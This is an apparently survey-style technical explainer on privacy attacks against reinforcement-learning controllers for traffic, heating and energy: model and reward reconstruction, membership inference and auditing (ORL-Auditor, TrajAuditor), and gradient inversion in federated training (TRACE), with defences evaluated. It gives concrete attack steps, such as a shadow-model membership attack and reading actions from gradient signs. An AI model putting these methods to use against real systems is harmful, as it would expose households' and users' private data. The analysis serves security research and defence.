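Training solves for $Q$ using the transition probabilities $P$ from the environment, whereas P-learning takes the values and rewards as known and solves for $P$. It starts with a guess for $P$ and adjusts it to shrink the difference between the two sides of the equation.

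The values learned for one goal often fit several possible outcomes of an action. In the small grid, the value of moving down from S shows that the next square is three moves from the goal, but that could be either the square below S or the middle square of the bottom row. An attacker who knows that the robot moves one square at a time can rule out the middle square. Without such a rule, more goals help, because each adds an equation. If an action can lead to $N$ known states, $N-1$ goals with generic rewards are enough to find the probabilities, which must add up to one. If each action has a single certain outcome, one goal is usually enough.

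Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect models of a four-room maze from trained agents. The agents had trained on one goal when movement was certain, four when wind could push them off course, and 20 when they could teleport at random. The researchers also tested a simulated two-joint arm trained to reach four positions. The recovered model had a normalized squared error of 0.00012, although the agent's value estimates were quite poor, with an error of 0.57. New policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were close to optimal, even at reaching a target speed, a task the original agent had never practised. Someone who stole such a network would have a working simulator of the machine as well as its controller.

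This does not carry over directly to the Cologne signal, which has one reward function, observes only part of the state and, because it uses PPO, has no action-value network. Letcher and colleagues exclude partial observation and agents without action values from their results. They also prove that the values for a single reward function can't determine the transition probabilities in some environments with random outcomes, even if the attacker has those values for every policy and discount factor.

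With enough goals, the policy alone can be sufficient. The attacker in Richens and colleagues' proof repeatedly gives an agent two incompatible goals, either of which would count as success. The agent's first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and from many such choices the attacker can estimate the transition probabilities. Suppose that the agent can handle sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals and that its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The error is then at most

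$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a 50% chance and a perfect agent that can handle 51 sub-goals, the bound is 0.1. They also prove that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that randomize their actions, though the recovered model is less accurate.

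The proof applies to systems that accept instructions, such as a warehouse robot that an operator can send anywhere. A traffic signal has a fixed goal, so an attacker can't probe it by giving it different goals.

Pan and colleagues suggest that policies that work in many environments should leak less, though they did not test this as a defence. Letcher and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. When they varied the size of the arm's network, better-performing agents contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. But what a policy needs to store depends on whether training varied the places or the goals. A robot that can navigate any building doesn't need to store the plan of a particular one, while a robot that can reach any room in one building needs to know that building.

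### Working out the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Reward reconstruction is the use of this method to uncover a reward function that the owner wants to keep secret. The attacker usually needs a model of the environment as well as trajectories or the policy itself.

The attacker can't recover the exact formula, because many formulas lead to the same behaviour. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

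$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, the added terms are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is bounded, everything cancels except its value at the start. This change, called potential shaping, therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

The Cologne reward, the drop in congestion $C(s) - C(s')$, is an example. Setting $\Phi = -C$ gives

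$$C(s) - C(s') = -(1-\gamma)\,C(s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

so the reward is a shaped version of a small penalty on congestion itself. For the step that earned 0.45 in the earlier example, the penalty gives −0.0165. Yet both have the same optimal policy, and nobody could tell from that policy which one the designers had used.

This ambiguity is mostly harmless for an attacker, because shaping also preserves the ranking of all other policies. If the formula gave buses more weight than cars, so would its shaped versions. But other ambiguities remain. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and a small change in the weight of buses may not change any decisions by a controller that always takes the best action.

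Controllers that randomize can reveal more. If a controller chooses better actions more often, according to a known rule, an attacker can infer from its action probabilities how much better those actions are. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), potential shaping is then essentially the only ambiguity left, and more data from the same system won't remove it. The attacker also needs the right discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that reward functions an observer can't tell apart under one discount factor may rank policies differently under another.

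### Does noise hide the reward?

In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested reward reconstruction against policies trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one piece of data can affect the result. They used 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice to a goal. Half the grids had 25 squares and half had 100. They combined three training methods, including DQN and PPO, with several ways of adding noise to get eight kinds of private policy. They trained each kind at eight noise levels and once without noise.

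Prakash and colleagues tested an attack that reconstructed the reward function from the environment and the policy, both of which the attacker knew. The attack chose a reward function that had small values overall and made the policy better than its alternatives by a large margin. They measured its distance from the true reward in four ways. More noise did not make the reconstruction worse on any of these measures, and they concluded that privacy protection for the policy does not also protect the reward.

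The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to. At the strictest setting for DQN and PPO, the noise had a standard deviation of 94,229, while the training signal it was meant to hide had been scaled to a sensitivity of 1. A policy trained under that much noise should contain almost nothing about the reward. If its reconstruction was no worse than one from a noise-free policy, the attack probably recovered little from either. The distance measures also compare rewards square by square, so they would count a harmlessly shaped version of the true reward as an error. Some of the reconstructed maps show real structure, such as a bar of obstacles and blocks of high reward, but these came from value iteration, a simpler method without a neural network.

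A better reason to doubt that this kind of noise protects the reward is that Prakash and colleagues' privacy guarantee makes it hard to distinguish reward functions that differ only slightly. An attacker who wants to know which places or users have priority doesn't need such fine distinctions. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri make a similar objection in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024).

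Chirra and colleagues also studied an older protection, in which the controller acts as randomly as possible while earning a minimum reward. They prove that it fails against an observer who knows exactly how often the controller takes each action in each state. However low the minimum is, the controller still favours better actions, so the observer can recover a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. In their tests, ten recorded runs were enough to recover a reward whose best policy performed almost as well as the true optimum.

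A controller can instead mislead an observer by deliberately visiting some low-reward states. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, report that deceptive policies for a simulated network-defence problem kept at least 98% of the optimal reward. A traffic signal could do the same only by sometimes giving green to the wrong approach, which would delay drivers.

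### What transport and energy controllers could reveal

An attacker may also want to know what a controller is sensing. In *Empirical study of privacy inference attack against deep reinforcement learning models*, Zhou, Mo and colleagues (2023) use trajectories to infer which variables a policy observed and what their values were, and report a high success rate for both. This would gain an attacker little at a junction, where anyone can see the queues, but a heating controller's actions might show when people are at home.

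| What could leak | Possible example | Closest demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Site layout | The floor plan of a building where a delivery robot works, or the connections in a power network | Pan and colleagues recovered small simulated floor plans |
| Equipment limits and physical conditions | The maximum output of a battery, or the grip of a road | Pan and colleagues identified road friction in a racing simulator, from five options |
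| Priorities between users | The weight of buses against cars, or which customers lose power first | Chirra and colleagues recovered rewards in small grids and a simulated computer network |
| Sensor readings | Room temperatures or occupancy | Zhou and colleagues inferred observations from trajectories |

The racing simulator is the closest of these tests to transport, but it is still very different from a traffic signal or a power network. If a controller was trained in simulation, an attack that infers its training environment would recover the simulator's settings, which may differ from those of the real site.

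The information at risk depends on what outsiders already know. A junction's layout is public, so its controller's priorities are more likely to be secret. Anyone can guess that a heating controller aims for comfort at low cost, but its behaviour may reflect how well the building holds heat and when people use it.

Selling the same controller to many cities could make its priorities easier to work out. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that a reward can't be fully identified from one policy, but can be determined up to a constant from policies that share the reward and have suitably different dynamics. If a vendor used one reward formula at junctions with different traffic, an observer could in principle combine recordings from several junctions to narrow down the weights. The observer would need a good model of traffic at each junction and enough recordings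 to estimate how the signal responds in each situation.

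## Can an outsider tell whose records were used in training?

In membership inference, an attacker who has a record and some access to a controller's policy $\pi$ tries to decide whether the record was in the training set $D$. The record is usually a trajectory $\tau$, such as one day of temperatures and heating commands from one home. In the batch version, the attacker makes one decision about a whole group of trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$. This version often fits questions about people better, because a household that joins a heating trial for one winter contributes a hundred or so daily trajectories.

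The question matters only if the controller was trained on real records, which for traffic signals usually means offline training on an archive. Even then, an hour of a junction's log combines many people's journeys, so a positive result would reveal more about who owned the archive than about who drove through the junction.

### Why prediction loss is a poor guide

For a classifier, the simplest test uses the prediction loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training lowers this loss on the training records, sometimes because the network memorizes them. A network might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 for a photo it trained on and 0.80 for a similar new one, which makes the losses 0.01 and 0.22. The attacker guesses that every record with a loss below some threshold was used in training.

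A trajectory has no correct labels to put into this formula. The recorded action may have been a bad one that the controller learned to avoid, so a controller that would choose a different action may still have been trained on that record. The nearest equivalent to the loss is the temporal-difference error, the gap between $Q(s,a)$ and its training target. But the target contains the network's own estimate for the next step, so a small gap shows that the network's estimates are consistent with each other. They may be just as consistent along a trajectory that was not used in training.

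*TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured this error for six offline training algorithms on three simulated robots. When the used and unused trajectories came from the same policy, the errors were almost identical. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they averaged 6.5 for both sets when a tenth of the data was left out of training. When the unused trajectories came from a more skilled policy, the average was 6.8 for the used trajectories and 44.7 for the unused ones.

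Much of the gap in that second result has nothing to do with membership. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the gap was 91.8 when the skilled policy's trajectories were left out of training, but it was still 63.4 for controllers trained on both sets. So about two-thirds of the apparent signal came from the difference between the two kinds of trajectory.

### An attack that compares actions

Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Where Did You Learn That From?*, instead compared a controller's actions with those in the record. They attacked a policy trained offline with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). This algorithm first trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, then adjusts the proposals slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The resulting policy's actions stay close to those in its training records, which probably makes it easier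 to attack.

The attack has four steps:

1. Collect trajectories from the same kind of source as the private data and train a shadow model on them with BCQ.
2. Run the shadow model and record the trajectories it produces.
3. Pair each output with a training trajectory that has the same starting state, and label the pair positive. Pair outputs with trajectories that the shadow model did not train on, and label these negative. Keep only the actions, and trim or pad the sequences to equal length.
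4. Train a classifier on the pairs. Then pair the target's outputs with the candidate trajectories and let the classifier decide.

Gomrokchi and colleagues classified single trajectories with a temporal convolutional network, which detects patterns over both short and long stretches of a sequence. For batches, they stacked 50 pairs into one block and used a residual network, a design common in image recognition. They tested both classifiers on three simulated robots, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant. The table gives the average accuracy for different limits on trajectory length. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

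| Maximum steps | Hopper, single / batch | Half-Cheetah, single / batch | Ant, single / batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% / 72% | 55% / 65% | 62% / 88% |
| 50 | 76% / 89% | 70% / 84% | 69% / 94% |
| 100 | 82% / 96% | 79% / 86% | 71% / 97% |
| 200 | 83% / 95% | 81% / 96% | 79% / 98% |
| 500 | 84% / 97% | not reported | not reported |

In their summary, Gomrokchi and colleagues report accuracy above 84% for single trajectories and 97% for batches on two tasks. Their detailed results are a little weaker. Accuracy for single trajectories reached 84% only on Hopper, with an error margin of 11 percentage points over five runs.

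Longer trajectories gave the classifier more to compare, but a higher step limit also let the controllers earn more reward and learn better policies, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. At the Cologne signal's pace, 10 steps would last under two minutes and 200 steps about half an hour.

Shuffling during training did not prevent the attack. Although BCQ trains on single steps drawn at random from a replay buffer, the finished policy produces a new ordered sequence when it runs. The classifier compares that sequence with the candidate.

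### Detecting a trajectory or its source

The attacker in this experiment needs the candidate trajectory, more data from the same kind of source, the same training algorithm, and a way to run the target policy from a chosen starting state. Nobody can choose the starting state of a real junction, so an attacker there would need a good simulation and either a copy of the policy or query access to it.

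The choice of non-members raises a more serious doubt. Gomrokchi and colleagues labelled a pair of trajectories by whether both belonged to the same trained model, and a separately initialized data collector supplied the private records. If each collector had its own hopping style, and BCQ imitated it, the classifier could succeed by matching styles. It would then detect which collection the policy had learned from, but not whether a particular trajectory was included.

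Tests on single 10-step Hopper trajectories were right 67% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote over 50 of them would be right about 99% of the time, but the batch classifier was right only 72% of the time. This weakly suggests that tests on trajectories from the same source tend to be right or wrong together, though a poorly trained batch classifier could also explain the gap.

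In *ORL-AUDITOR*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct check by splitting each dataset at random into two halves, training a controller on each half, and using the other half as its non-members. With members and non-members drawn from the same source, the attack's test accuracy fell to 45–48%, slightly worse than guessing. They concluded that controllers trained on two halves of the same dataset behave too much alike for the attack to work.

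This is good evidence that differences between sources explain part of the original result, but it does not prove that single trajectories leave no trace. The classifier scored only about 50% even on its own training pairs. Large networks can often memorize even random labels, so its training may have failed. Two of the three tasks also differed from those in the original experiment.

### What 84% accuracy means when members are rare

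Suppose that the attack does work as well as the headline figure. It detects 84% of members (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 84% of non-members (its specificity). An attacker tests 10,000 trajectories, of which 1%, or 100, were in the training data. The test flags 84 of these members, but also 1,584 of the 9,900 non-members. The share of positive results that are right is

$$\frac{84}{84 + 1{,}584} \approx 5\%.$$

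A positive result raises the chance of membership about fivefold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. For batches, where sensitivity and specificity are 97%, about a quarter of positives would be correct if 1% of batches were members. The accuracy figures look much better because published tests typically use about as many members as non-members.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a test makes. A second test could find only 68.1% of members but wrongly flag just 0.1% of non-members, and its accuracy on a balanced sample would also be 84%. Among the same 10,000 trajectories, it would flag about 68 members and 10 non-members, so 87% of the trajectories it flagged would be members.

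The Hopper attack fell between these two. At 500 steps it found 75% of members on average, and 92% of the records it flagged were members. On a sample with equal numbers of members and non-members, that implies a false-positive rate of about 6.5%. At that rate, if only 1% of records were members, only about one in ten flagged records would be a member.

For this reason, the share of members that a test finds at a very low false-positive rate is a better measure of the threat than accuracy. If 1% of candidates are members and the test finds 84% of them, the false-positive rate has to be below 0.1% for nine in ten positives to be right. A test that finds only a few members at that rate can still expose them, even if its overall accuracy is close to 50%. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure detection at a 0.1%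 false-positive rate for language models trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. They also report that an auditor with the weights from before and after this training can rank a used question above an unused one about 80% of the time.

### Auditing a dataset with value estimates

Du and colleagues developed ORL-Auditor for dataset owners who suspect that somebody trained a controller on their data without permission. The auditor has the whole dataset and can send observations to the suspect controller, but cannot see inside it or collect new data.

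The auditor first trains a critic on the dataset to estimate action values, and trains 15 shadow models on the same data, each from a different random start. For each trajectory under test, every shadow model receives the recorded states and outputs its own actions. The critic scores these actions, producing a sequence of values for each model. The auditor then tests the suspect controller in the same way.

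The auditor then averages the shadow models' sequences and measures how far each model's sequence lies from this average. Let $d_s$ be the suspect's distance, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the distances. Grubbs' test, a standard check for outliers, computes

$$G = \frac{|d_s - \mu|}{\sigma}.$$

With 16 distances and a significance level of 1%, the limit is about 2.75. If $G$ exceeds it, the suspect behaves unlike models trained on the dataset, and the auditor clears it. Otherwise the auditor concludes that the suspect used the trajectory.

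Du and colleagues tested the audit on simulations of a lunar lander, a two-legged walker and Ant, with four training algorithms for each. Using their default distance measure, it correctly identified an average of 98.4% of the cases in which the suspect controller had trained on the dataset. It wrongly flagged controllers trained on other data in 1.7% of cases. The false-positive rate was highest, at 11.7%, for one algorithm on the walker. The audit also worked on public datasets from Google and DeepMind, with no false positives under the default measure, but that test was easier because the data ranged from expert to random behaviour.

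The test starts from the assumption that the suspect controller used the data, and the auditor looks for evidence to clear it. A significance level of 1% therefore limits the chance of clearing a controller that used the data. Du and colleagues describe this level as giving the auditor 99% confidence in the verdict, but it sets no limit on false accusations. A stricter level makes false accusations more likely, because a controller then has to behave even more unusually to be cleared. For the walker's worst case, levels of 0.1% and 0.01% reduced the share of innocent controllers cleared by more than ten percentage points.

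ORL-Auditor's verdicts are also less specific than they appear. It gives a separate answer for each trajectory, but in the main tests, the controllers that had not used the audited data had all trained on entirely different datasets. Du and colleagues never tested it on a controller that had trained on all of the audited dataset except the trajectory in question.

Another of their experiments comes close to answering that question. They split the training data into five parts, trained a sub-model on each, and answered queries about a trajectory using only sub-models that had not trained on it. The audit still returned a positive result at least 99% of the time on the three main tasks. Detection was lower on Half-Cheetah, falling to 52% for one algorithm. So in most cases the audit detected the general character of the dataset, even without sub-models trained on the trajectory. This works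 for proving that somebody copied an archive, but it would not show that they used one household's records.

### Checking whether a controller has forgotten

Gong and colleagues adapted the method to check whether their deletion technique, TrajDeleter, had removed the influence of chosen trajectories. Their test, TrajAuditor, starts from the original controller, which is known to have trained on those trajectories. Five short rounds of further training produce five shadow models, with a small fraction of the training needed to build them from scratch. Adding slight noise to the recorded states four times gives 20 reference sequences per trajectory. TrajAuditor then compares these references with the values that the tested controller assigns to its own actions, again using Grubbs' test.

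To measure the error rates, Gong and colleagues left out between 1% and 15% of the trajectories and retrained controllers from scratch on the rest. They made sure both sets came from the same policy. On average, 98.9% of TrajAuditor's positive results were right, and it found 80.3% of the trajectories that were in the training data. The 98.9% figure depends on the mix of used and unused trajectories, as in the base-rate example, so the false-positive rate is easier to interpret. When 1% or 5% of the data was left out, TrajAuditor wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of the left-out trajectories, and 9.8% in the worst case.

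This is the strongest evidence here that individual trajectories can leave a trace, because the test compares used and unused records from the same source. It is also a little puzzling, because the value sequences of these kinds of controller apparently differed between the two sets, while their temporal-difference errors hardly did. Independent repetitions would help settle whether the trace is real.

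When checking a deletion, a missed trajectory is the more worrying error, because a negative result is supposed to show that the record no longer influences the controller. TrajAuditor gave negative results for about a fifth of the records that were still in the training data. For one algorithm on Hopper, it missed 46% of them when the left-out set was 1% of the data. An owner who relied on it could wrongly tell people that their records were gone.

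| Test | What the tester needs | Used records found | Unused records wrongly flagged | What the test compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomrokchi and colleagues, Hopper, 500 steps | Similar data, the training algorithm and the target's output | 75% | About 6.5% | Trajectories that did or did not belong to the same trained model |
| ORL-Auditor, by Du and colleagues | The whole dataset and query access | 98.4% | 1.7% | Controllers trained on the dataset or on another one |
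| TrajAuditor, by Gong and colleagues | The dataset, the original controller and value estimates from both controllers | 80.3% | 1.7% | Used and unused trajectories from the same policy |

Gong and colleagues do not classify TrajAuditor as a membership inference attack, because an outsider would not normally have a controller known to have been trained on the record.

### The same test for an owner or an intruder

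A city that suspects a vendor of training a commercial controller on its signal logs could run the same calculation. The city would send the recorded queues to the controller and compare the responses with those of its own shadow models. A vendor who expected this audit could add noise to the controller's actions. In Du and colleagues' tests, strong noise made the audit miss more of the controllers that had used the data, but it also cut performance by up to 25% for one algorithm.

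An intruder could also try to find out whether a particular person's records were used in training. Suppose a utility trains a heating controller on records from a trial for low-income households. A landlord who has one home's thermostat log and can query the controller might try to find out whether the tenant took part. The landlord already knows the temperatures, but learning that the tenant took part would also give a clue about their income.

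Unlike the landlord, the owner has the full dataset, which ORL-Auditor needs to train its critic and shadow models. The landlord would have to find similar records elsewhere, and might then detect only that the home resembled those in the trial. The owner may also have other grounds for suspicion, such as a former employee who joined the vendor. In that case, the probability that the data was used is already much higher than 1% before the test, so a positive result is more likely to be right.

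The first disadvantage does not apply to an intruder who has the full archive. For instance, someone who had slipped false records into a public dataset could use this kind of audit to look for controllers trained on it.

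## Does training together without sharing raw records keep them private?

Membership inference usually targets a finished controller, but federated training also exposes information while the controller is still learning. In each round, every participant sends the server either its new weights or a gradient, a list of numbers showing how its data would change each weight. Anyone who reads such an update may be able to reconstruct the data used to compute it.

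People want to train home battery controllers together without sharing raw records because data from a single home has little variety, and pooling the meter readings of many homes could reveal when people are away. Sievers, Henrich and colleagues (2025), in *Federated reinforcement learning for sustainable and cost-efficient energy management*, tested this federated approach on a public dataset of household electricity use. With their best algorithm, homes that trained together had 5.0% lower electricity costs and 4.6% lower emissions than homes that trained alone. Sending model updates instead of raw records can also save bandwidth and time, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026).

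### Who trains controllers this way

Most of the examples in energy and transport are still proposals. Sievers and colleagues worked with recorded data, and Takac, Cuadrado Avila and colleagues (2025), in *Federated reinforcement learning-based system and method for cooperative energy optimization*, patented a similar scheme for household batteries and local grids. A 2024 field test in Herford, Germany, put AI battery controllers into homes. But according to ESS News' *Using decentralized AI for grid-friendly charging of battery storage systems* (2024), the researchers first recorded the households' electricity use for several months and trained on that data. The article mentions no exchange of weights.

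For electric cars, *PHANTOM* (2025) simulates charging managers that share a federated model across several distribution grids. Other projects only forecast demand. For example, *Federated Learning for Early Prediction of EV Charging Demand* (2026) trains a model across the charging points of one depot.

NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes the clearest case of real use. The company has run its system in production for over a year, passing weights between data centres in different countries to train models that, for example, detect traffic lights and signs. The system does not use reinforcement learning or train models inside customers' cars. Solooki writes in *From Pilot to Production* that most federated learning in transport is still at the pilot stage. Solooki works for a company that deploys such systems, so has some interest in stressing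 how hard it is to move from pilot to production.

### How one update reveals an action

In actor-critic training, each update depends on the *advantage* $\hat A$, an estimate of how much better the chosen action turned out than the critic expected. The last layer of the policy network produces one number per action, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns these numbers into probabilities $\pi_k$. For a single step, the gradient of the training loss with respect to output $k$ is

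$$g_k = \begin{cases} \hat A\,(\pi_k - 1) & \text{for the action taken,} \\ \hat A\,\pi_k & \text{for every other action.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a controller has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, takes the second, and gets an advantage of 2. The gradients are then

$$(2 \times 0.5,\;\; 2 \times (0.3 - 1),\;\; 2 \times 0.2) = (1.0,\; -1.4,\; 0.4).$$

The second number is the only negative one. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the number for the action taken always has the opposite sign from all the others. A negative advantage flips every sign, but the number for that action still differs in sign from the rest. With only two actions, the two numbers are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the attacker also needs to know whether the advantage was positive to identify the action taken.

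The server receives gradients for the weights, not for the outputs. If the network adds a constant (a bias) to each output, the gradient for that bias is exactly $g_k$. Otherwise, the server can add up the gradients for all the weights leading into output $k$. If the network's hidden units never go below zero, as is common, this sum is $g_k$ times a positive factor that is the same for every action. Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* that this recovers the exact action when no other term in the loss affects these weights.

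In practice it often has one. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. With a typical bonus weight of 0.01, it changes the three gradients above by 0.0017, −0.0005 and −0.0012, too little to matter. But if the advantage were only 0.002, the totals would be about 0.0027, −0.0019 and −0.0008, and the odd sign would wrongly point to the first action. Bhujel and colleagues give a condition for the action to remain recoverable. In this example, the advantage has to be above about 0.01 or below about −0.01. The method also fails when the policy gives the chosen action a probability close to 1, because all the gradients then shrink towards zero.

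A DQN controller offers even less protection. Its loss involves only the value of the action taken, so in a one-step gradient the entries for all the other outputs are zero.

### Recovering what the controller sensed

The first layer can reveal the observation just as directly. If input $x_j$ feeds a hidden unit whose error signal is $\delta$, the gradient is $x_j\delta$ for the connecting weight and $\delta$ for the unit's bias. Dividing the first by the second gives $x_j$. For a network like the one at the Cologne junction, a server with the gradient from a single decision could therefore recover all sixteen inputs. Queue lengths are public anyway, but a heating controller of the same design might use room temperatures as inputs.

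Camera images usually pass through layers that reuse the same weights across the picture, so simple division no longer works. The attacker can instead use *gradient inversion*, a search for data that would have produced the observed update. The attacker starts with a random observation and action, computes their gradient using the known weights, and adjusts the observation and action until their gradient matches the real one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, consider reconstruction harder than membership inference because the attacker has no candidate record to test.

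Reinforcement learning makes it harder to reconstruct private records from shared gradients. In value-based training, the reward and the next observation affect the gradient only through one number, the training target. Many combinations give the same target, so a guess that reproduces the gradient exactly can still be wrong. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) describes an attack that narrows the options by penalizing unusual observations, impossible rewards and transitions that disagree with a learned model of the environment. The attacker needs about 0.3% of the training data to set this up.

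He and Anle also show that the attack weakens when a gradient averages several steps. On the video game Pong, it often produced useless noise with more than three steps. Hopper, the one-legged robot, has far fewer inputs. There, the attack's average squared error was about 250 times as large for ten steps as for one, but still only 0.0003.

### Rebuilding a robot's journey

Bhujel and colleagues' attack, TRACE, exploits the similarity between a robot's successive camera views. A neural network compresses each gradient, combines it with the preceding gradients and the images already reconstructed, and outputs the next image and action. The attack targeted simulated robots navigating to a point inside a home. The robots saw 84×84-pixel colour images and had five actions: move forward, turn left or right, and look up or down. The network was trained on 108 indoor scenes and tested on 100 eight-step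 sequences from 12 other scenes.

Image quality is measured in decibels, as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square error is

$$\text{error} = 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}.$$

TRACE's 18.8 dB means its pixels are typically off by about 11.5% of the full brightness range ($10^{-0.94} \approx 0.115$). The table shows the results for robots trained with PPO. Guessing would get the action right 20% of the time.

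| Attack | Image quality | Typical pixel error | Actions recovered | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Leakage from Gradients | 5.5 dB | 53% | 16.6% | 31 s |
| Inverting Gradients | 8.7 dB | 37% | 31.5% | 39 s |
| Learning to Invert | 16.8 dB | 14% | 100% | 1.2 ms |
| TRACE | 18.8 dB | 11.5% | 100% | 4.5 ms |

The first two attacks search separately for each image. They were at a disadvantage because Bhujel and colleagues gave them a simplified version of the robot's training loss, so they had to match gradients using the wrong formula. Learning to Invert is a fairer comparison. Like TRACE, it trains a network on examples in advance, but it treats each step separately. It recovered the actions just as well as TRACE, so TRACE's advantage over it is moderately better images.

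At 18.8 dB, a recovered image is likely to show the layout of a room and its larger objects, but not the text on a letter. A test with heavily randomized gradients gives a rough idea of the lower end of the scale. The recovered actions in that test were close to random guesses, but the images still scored 12.1 dB, an error of about 25%, probably because TRACE had learned what rooms generally look like. The error at 18.8 dB is less than half that. With training data from the target scenes, the quality rose to as much as 23.8 dB, an error of 6.5%.

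TRACE needs a lot of computation before it can attack quickly. Its main attack network has about 2.3 billion parameters and took 10.6 hours to train on six high-end graphics processors. Each new robot architecture needed its own attack network. For a small vision transformer, a different type of image network, TRACE still recovered 99% of actions, but the quality of the recovered images dropped to 14.0 dB.

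### What the server needs to know

TRACE assumes that the attacker knows the weights, which is realistic for a curious server because the server sends them out. An outsider who intercepted the updates would also need the weights and have to get past any encryption.

The attacker also needs example trajectories from similar tasks, though not very many. With a tenth of the usual unaugmented examples, TRACE still recovered every action, and image quality fell only to 16.3 dB. But these examples came from the same simulator as the test scenes, and nobody has shown that an attacker trained in simulation can reconstruct views from a real robot's camera. Bhujel and colleagues also froze each robot's network while they trained and tested the attack. In real federated training the weights change every round, so an attacker might have to keep retraining the attack.

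The least realistic assumption is that each robot sends a separate gradient for every step, in order. Federated systems normally send much coarser updates. In *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (2026), for example, each simulated participant runs for 40 steps and trains locally before sending its new weights.

### When an update covers many steps

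Bhujel and colleagues tested milder averaging, over the gradients of four or eight consecutive steps. The attacker tried to reconstruct the last image in each group and estimate the share of each action, but not the order of the actions. An attacker trained from scratch on four-step averages reached an image quality of 17.0 dB. Its estimated action shares were off by 30 percentage points in total, compared with 43 for assuming that all five actions were equally common. With eight steps, image quality was 16.0 dB and the action shares were off by 27 points, only slightly better than the 30 from assuming equal shares.

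Averaging hid the actions much better than the images, probably because a robot's view changes little over a few steps. Real training could blur the images more, because PPO usually shuffles its data and passes over it several times before sending new weights. Bhujel and colleagues did not test this setup.

Small controllers may leak more from updates averaged over many steps than the camera results suggest. The microgrid controller has three inputs, so 40 steps contain 120 sensor readings, while its network has more than 4,000 weights. The update therefore has enough numbers to encode every reading, though several rounds of local training would make the readings harder to extract. By contrast, one PPO batch at the Cologne junction contains 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 readings, and the network has only 5,768 weights, so in general the update can't determine every reading.

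Training together without sharing raw records can still reveal a general fact about the data. In *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*, Salehi, Aras and colleagues (2026) simulated cars that learned routes together by sending locally trained weights to a roadside unit. After 100 rounds, an attack on the unprotected updates identified a car's starting road 91% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For a private car, that could be the street where the driver lives. This attack seems closer to what a real server could do than TRACE, because it works on ordinary federated updates and needs only one fact about each car.

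### Hiding each update in the total

The server only needs the sum of the updates, and *secure aggregation* lets it compute the sum without reading any of them. Suppose three homes have the values 5, 3 and 7 for one weight. They agree on random masks that add up to zero, such as +20, −50 and +30, and send 25, −47 and 37. The server adds these to get the correct total, 15, but can't tell what any one home contributed.

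Rashid, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecFD-FL*, tried this on real charging records from stations and individual cars. Masking made the correlation between an attacker's reconstruction and the true data 8 to 15 times lower. Their system only forecasts demand, but the masks would work the same way for a controller's weights. However, the masks protect only the data they are applied to, and each participant also sends the server an unmasked frequency profile of its average charging data to help it weight the updates.

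A total also gives little privacy if few participants contribute to it. With three homes, two that cooperate with the server can subtract their own values from the total to find the third home's. The masks cancel only if every update arrives, so a system for cars with patchy connections needs a way to handle missing updates. NVIDIA's system has no total to hide an update in, because the server collects from only one site at a time.

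Even perfect secure aggregation protects only the training process. It doesn't change the finished policy, so the membership tests that work on a trained controller still apply.

### Pruning, rounding and noise

Bhujel and colleagues also tested ways to alter each gradient before sending it. Pruning keeps only the largest entries, and quantization rounds every entry to a small set of values. DP-SGD limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise, which gives a formal differential privacy guarantee. The table gives results for PPO, where an image similarity of 1 means the images are identical.

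| Change to the gradient | Image similarity | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 99.9% |
| Keep the largest 10% of entries | 0.62 | 99.9% |
| Round to 8 bits | 0.62 | 99.9% |
| Round to 4 bits | 0.42 | 37.9% |
| Round to 2 bits | 0.38 | 19.4% |
| Add noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.60 | 94.9% |
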